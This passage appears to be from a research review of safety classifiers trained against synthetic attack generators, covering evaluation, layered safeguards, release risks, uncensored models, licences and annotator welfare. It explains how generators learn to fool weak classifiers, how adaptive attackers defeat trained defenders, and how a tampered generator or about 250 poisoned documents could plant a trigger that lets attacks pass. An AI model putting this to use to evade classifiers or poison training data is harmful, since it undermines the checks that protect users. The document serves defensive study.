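| RoBERTa-R4 (older hate-speech classifier) | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| HateBERT (older hate-speech classifier) | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| HarmAug's classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Each generator appeared to succeed when scored by the classifier that trained it. The generators trained with the two older classifiers had found text that those classifiers wrongly scored as harmful. HarmAug's classifier did much better, though it had learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so the two were likely to agree. The prompts that exploited the weaker classifiers were also more alike, with a smaller average distance between their embeddings (last column).

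Yu and colleagues try to prevent this with a quality score. Their generator rewrites each training example four times, and the generator's original version grades every rewrite from 1 to 5. Training favours rewrites that score at least 3 and that the classifier gets wrong. Because the generator is grading its own work, the scores may miss some of its faults. When better pairs run out, training can also favour a poor rewrite that fooled the classifier over a good one that didn't.

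Qi and colleagues use a written list of rewording strategies instead of training a generator. Their attacker adds a new strategy only if it differs enough from the existing ones and works on an aligned model. The list reduces repetition and keeps strategies that used to work, which a retrained generator might lose. For each training prompt, the attacker makes a limited number of attempts to get a wrong verdict from the classifier, which then trains on the first successful attempt or, if none succeeds, on the last one.

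### Results from outside the loop

A classifier trained jointly with an attack generator should do well against that generator, so testing it on attacks from other sources is more useful. Published results vary a good deal in how independent the test attacks are of the training loop.

| Method | What it trains | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuoGuard (Deng and colleagues) | Classifier | Six public English benchmarks | Average F1 of 74.9 |
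| CHILLGuard (Yu and colleagues) | Classifier | The team's own 51,745 Chinese texts | F1 of 89.8 |
| DARWIN-Guard (Qi and colleagues) | Classifier | Nine safety benchmarks | Average recall of 95.0% |
| MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment | Assistant | Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacker | Attacker succeeded over 92% of the time |

DuoGuard beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by an average of 11.5 points across six benchmarks, mainly because of RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, where DuoGuard scores 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scores 48.5. Without that test, the lead falls to about 5 points. DuoGuard does worse than Llama Guard 3 on two of the benchmarks, XSTest and OpenAI's moderation dataset.

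CHILLGuard scores about 12 points higher than the next-best classifier, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. But the test texts come from the same pipeline as part of CHILLGuard's training data and follow the same list of 31 harms. Yu and colleagues wrote that list to fit Chinese regulations, which puts classifiers built for other policies at a disadvantage.

DARWIN-Guard combines high recall with few false alarms. It allowed nearly 100% of prompts in six benign datasets and scored best among the compared classifiers on two tests of over-blocking. That makes it the most promising of the three, although it started from Qwen3Guard, an already capable classifier. Its 95% recall was measured on unfamiliar attacks from fixed benchmarks, so it is still unclear how well it would detect attacks from someone adapting to it.

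Only the last row of the table involves an adaptive attacker from outside the loop, and the defenders in that test failed. They were assistants, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers, and the team that attacked them had built a competing system. A classifier could still fail for the same reason, because training against one attacker mostly covers the attacks that attacker can find.

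It is also unclear how much the classifiers gain from updating the generator. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains one agent to resist an attacker that keeps learning, and another to resist an attacker whose weights are frozen but which still writes new attacks. A classifier developer could run the same comparison, then test both classifiers on attacks from a third attacker that neither was trained on. If they did equally well, the developer could skip training the generator and just produce more data.

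### What does a classifier add to other safeguards?

A determined attacker will probably find some way past a classifier, so its value depends on what else protects the system. Oblakov and colleagues treat an "unsafe" verdict as a signal to the application, which can then block, refuse or rewrite.

Recall alone doesn't show how much the classifier adds. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach an assistant that would refuse 900 of them on its own, and the classifier catches 90% of the 1,000. If the 100 it misses are the same 100 that get past the assistant, it prevents nothing. If its misses are independent of the assistant's, it stops 90 of those 100, and the share of attacks that succeed falls from 10% to 1%. Evaluations should therefore report recall on the attacks that get past every other safeguard. Anthropic came close to measuring this when it replayed red-team prompts and compared Claude's harmful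 answers with and without the classifiers.

A developer should count false alarms the same way, including only harmless requests that the assistant would have answered well without the classifier. Blocking a harmless request makes no difference if the assistant would have refused it anyway. A developer also has to decide whether the application lets everything through or blocks everything when the classifier is offline. Letting everything through is reasonable only if the other safeguards are strong.

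An adaptive test of the whole system would give attackers a fixed amount of time, let them adapt to each verdict, and count the goals for which they obtained a useful answer. The developer would repeat the test after each round of retraining, and should also record how often the classifier flagged the attackers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker triggers 19 flags on average before the first success, which gives the developer time to investigate or suspend the account. The developer loses this warning if the attacker can practise elsewhere. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weights are public, so an attacker could test prompts on a private copy and send only the one that works.

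## What are the risks of making, storing and publishing the attacks?

Publishing a classifier's training corpus carries a different risk from publishing its weights, because the corpus contains ready-made attacks. The danger depends on which kinds of text the corpus includes.

| Text | What an outsider could do with it | Does a prompt classifier need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Little, because they ask for dangerous information without supplying it | Yes |
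| Working jailbreaks | Use them on a live assistant until its developer blocks them | Yes, if it has to detect jailbreaks |
| Harmful replies | Follow the instructions, or train another model to give similar answers | No |

A prompt classifier does not take the assistant's reply as input, so its training data can leave out harmful replies. HarmAug's data includes them because its classifier also classifies replies. Lee and colleagues did not test training without harmful replies, but their synthetic data helped mainly on tests that contain only prompts. Checking whether a jailbreak works also produces a harmful reply, which the developer can delete after grading it.

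Harmful replies are risky to publish even when the information in them is easy to find, because people can use them to train other models to comply with harmful requests. The model that wrote HarmAug's harmful replies had stopped refusing after being fine-tuned on only about 100 harmful examples. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content on Hugging Face, at least 55 of them written by language models, and 454 uncensored models trained on such data.

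Most prompt injections ask for something ordinary, so publishing them reveals little. But a stored injection can affect an AI agent that opens the file containing it, so a team that uses coding agents should keep those agents away from the corpus.

### What developers release, and why

| Project | Released | Kept back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmAug | Code, classifier and synthetic dataset | Nothing mentioned | To let others reproduce and extend the work |
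| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Classifier weights | Corpus, internal test sets and evaluation code | None |
| Baszta | Code, on request | Classifier weights and corpus | The corpus includes gated and sensitive sources |

HarmAug is more open than Anthropic or 0DIN. It defines its synthetic dataset as including a harmful reply to each instruction, so the release probably contains the riskiest kind of text. Its ethics statement discusses cost, access and environmental impact, but not misuse of the data. Anthropic withholds parts of its method for security reasons, and 0DIN has a commercial reason to keep its threat feed private.

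Withholding a corpus makes a classifier's test scores harder to trust. Górski and colleagues compared their training data with public Polish benchmarks and found that the data contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard. They dropped that benchmark, on which their classifier would have had an F1 of 0.997. Only someone with access to the corpus could have found this overlap. Oblakov and colleagues also searched their own corpus for test items, but outsiders can't repeat the search. They published code that reproduces one of their results on a public test, but they acknowledge that no third party has reproduced their main comparison of classifiers.

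Developers have options between full release and secrecy. A developer could publish a SHA-256 hash of every training text so that outsiders could check for exact copies of test items without reading the corpus. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could also search for near-copies.

Publishing is most justified for plain harmful requests, which attackers can easily write themselves. It is better to share working jailbreaks only with vetted researchers, at least until the affected companies have had time to respond. Harmful replies about weapons or similar subjects should stay private, since they add the most risk and a prompt classifier doesn't use them.

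### How many uncensored models are there?

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on consumer hardware. Lin and colleagues' earlier total of 11,598 models included 8,647 compressed versions. Without them, the total is 2,951.

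Developers released about 89 original uncensored models a month before a tool that automates uncensoring appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. At least 1,055 accounts have produced such a model, and 61% of them published only one.

Compression is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. The largest, which describes itself as a team and takes requests from users, made 36%. The second largest made 11% and has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says copies of its models persist elsewhere. Removing an original model therefore does little to reduce supply once others have copied it.

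### How much of their use is malicious?

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their purpose was hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing other content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

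Lin and colleagues reported a much lower share in 2025, judging 14 of 229 GitHub projects (6%) to be malicious and most of the others benign. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that the researchers labeled "not safe for work", including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. Two security professionals reviewed the projects and had to agree on each one. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by a language model, with no human check, so its 25% is less reliable. The two groups also searched at different times and defined "malicious" differently.

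Neither percentage measures how often people misuse uncensored models. The 1,643 projects average only seven stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, and a few popular projects could account for most of the use. The studies also searched public code, but a company's program for generating training data would usually be private.

### Does defensive use add to the supply?

Downloading an existing uncensored model adds no new public copy, while a developer who uncensors a model and publishes it adds only one to the hundreds published each month.

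Making a capable model easier to run could matter more. According to 10a Labs, new GitHub projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase coincided with the growth of a service that makes compressed models easy to install, and it began before the surge in new uncensored models. A defender who uploads a compressed version of a modified model, or asks one of the large accounts to make one, may therefore help more attackers than a defender who keeps the model private.

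Others can also use published harmful replies to train more uncensored models. A developer who needs only plain harmful requests can often avoid both problems by using an aligned model, which did about as well as an uncensored one in HarmAug's comparison.

### Tampered generators and datasets

A developer who downloads a compressed uncensored model has to trust both the person who removed its refusals and the person who compressed it. For 21% of the original models, the published information does not indicate how the refusals were removed. Oblakov and colleagues name the two uncensored models they used but describe no check for tampering.

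Tampering with a generator could compromise a classifier even if every label is correct. Suppose an altered generator adds an unusual phrase to 1% of benign texts, while the phrase appears in 0.01% of attacks. If the classifier treats the phrase as independent evidence, seeing it divides the odds of an attack by 100. An attack that would normally score 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1. Adding the phrase lowers the odds to 0.19 and the score to 0.16, so the attack passes. A validator that checks whether each text fits its label would find nothing wrong, and an ordinary test set would not contain the phrase.

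A tampered public dataset could have the same effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The trigger made the models write gibberish, so the result doesn't show how many examples would compromise a classifier.

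Developers can look for rare phrases that occur almost entirely under one label and test whether adding them to known attacks changes the classifier's output. Using several generators from unrelated sources limits the influence of any one of them, as long as each produces both attacks and benign texts. Developers can also reduce risk by running downloaded models without internet access and avoiding file formats that can execute code when loaded.

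### Providers' terms and dataset licences

A model provider may restrict what customers generate and, separately, which models they train on the output. Górski and colleagues respected Azure's content filter, but a provider may still restrict how customers use text that passes its filter.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 barred customers from using output to develop competing models, with an exception for classifiers that the customer did not distribute or sell. A company that released a classifier trained on this output had to consider whether the classifier competed with OpenAI's products, which include a moderation classifier.

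Open-weight models also have licence conditions. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3 barred developers from using the model's output to improve any other large language model. The Llama 3.1 licence dropped this ban but required anyone distributing a model trained on the output to start its name with "Llama". A small text encoder may not count as a large language model, but a classifier made by fine-tuning a large language model probably does. Terms change often, so developers need to keep a copy of the licence that applied when they generated the data.

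A model's licence still applies after its refusals are removed. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites that used open-weight uncensored models, and 25 of those sites used models whose licences did not allow commercial use.

Combining datasets makes it harder to comply with their licences. Oblakov and colleagues accepted sources with permissive licences and excluded those that barred commercial use, required derived works to carry the same licence or stated no licence. But they applied this policy to broad families of sources, and their corpus has 19,551 source tags. They say they have not finished checking each source's exact licence. Their classifier's Apache 2.0 licence covers its weights and does not change the terms of the underlying data.

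### Content that is illegal to create or keep

Some texts are illegal regardless of licence, and a defensive purpose does not always excuse them. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual material involving children, and some, such as Canada, include written material. In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists academic research as an example, but a company testing a classifier may not be able to rely on that example.

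Of the 272 synthetic prompts about sex in Baszta's training data, 171 also carry a crime label because they refer to child abuse or trafficking. Górski and colleagues describe the wording as short and non-graphic, and say they produced and stored no real illegal material. They keep the corpus in access-controlled storage. A request that only names a subject generally carries less legal risk than a reply that depicts it, but developers need legal advice for each country before they generate either.

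Recent amendments to the EU AI Act add two prohibited practices, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes them as bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that apply from 2 December 2026. The bans cover placing AI systems on the market, so they seem more relevant to a company that supplies a generator than to one that stores test prompts.

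### Does the EU AI Act support Baszta's approach?

Górski and colleagues say that building a classifier from synthetic attacks, under documented controls, is consistent with the Act's rule on using data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. They cite Article 10(5), but the citation is out of date and the rule deals with a different problem.

According to AKOS, the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, five weeks before the date on Baszta's report. In its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law firm Orrick also says they are in force. The legislative tracker BILL lists among the changes the deletion of Article 10(5) and a new Article 4a on the same subject.

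The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that companies may, in exceptional cases, process special categories of personal data, such as information about a person's health, religion or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Attack prompts invented by a language model are not normally personal data, and training a classifier to recognise attacks is not the same as correcting bias.

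The exception's conditions also fit Baszta's corpus badly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that providers of high-risk systems must show that the processing is strictly necessary, restrict reuse of the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Another law firm, DLA Piper, notes that the exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not achieve the aim. Synthetic data is therefore an alternative to using the exception, which neither forbids nor authorises Baszta's synthetic attacks.

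Baszta's corpus includes translated Reddit posts about self-harm, which could reveal information about a real person's health. The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, governs the use of such posts. Article 4a would help the team only if it needed the posts to detect or correct bias.

### The people who read the attacks

Labelling can also distress human annotators, because it repeatedly exposes them to violent, hateful or sexual text. The annotators of Nvidia's AEGIS dataset each made more than 7,200 judgements on average. Volunteers made over 60,000 annotations of 6,885 texts for a Polish dataset that Górski and colleagues reused without adding annotations. Volunteers may have less access to support than employees.

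Some reviewers also have to write harmful text. When HiveTraceGuard-Pro's automatic check rejected a text meant to be harmful because it was a refusal or too mild, the person revising it presumably had to write the harmful content the generator had left out. In describing this step, the team mentions no support for the revisers and no limits on their exposure.

Language models can do some of the reading. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts, including some about child abuse, to each of 106 models, and had two language models rate how harmful the 5,830 replies were. But if models settle the easy cases and people see only the disputed ones, each hour of human review may become harder. Developers can limit the time reviewers spend on the worst material, offer them counselling and let them opt out of particular subjects. Reviewers who label prompts don't need to see the replies, which often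 contain the most graphic text.
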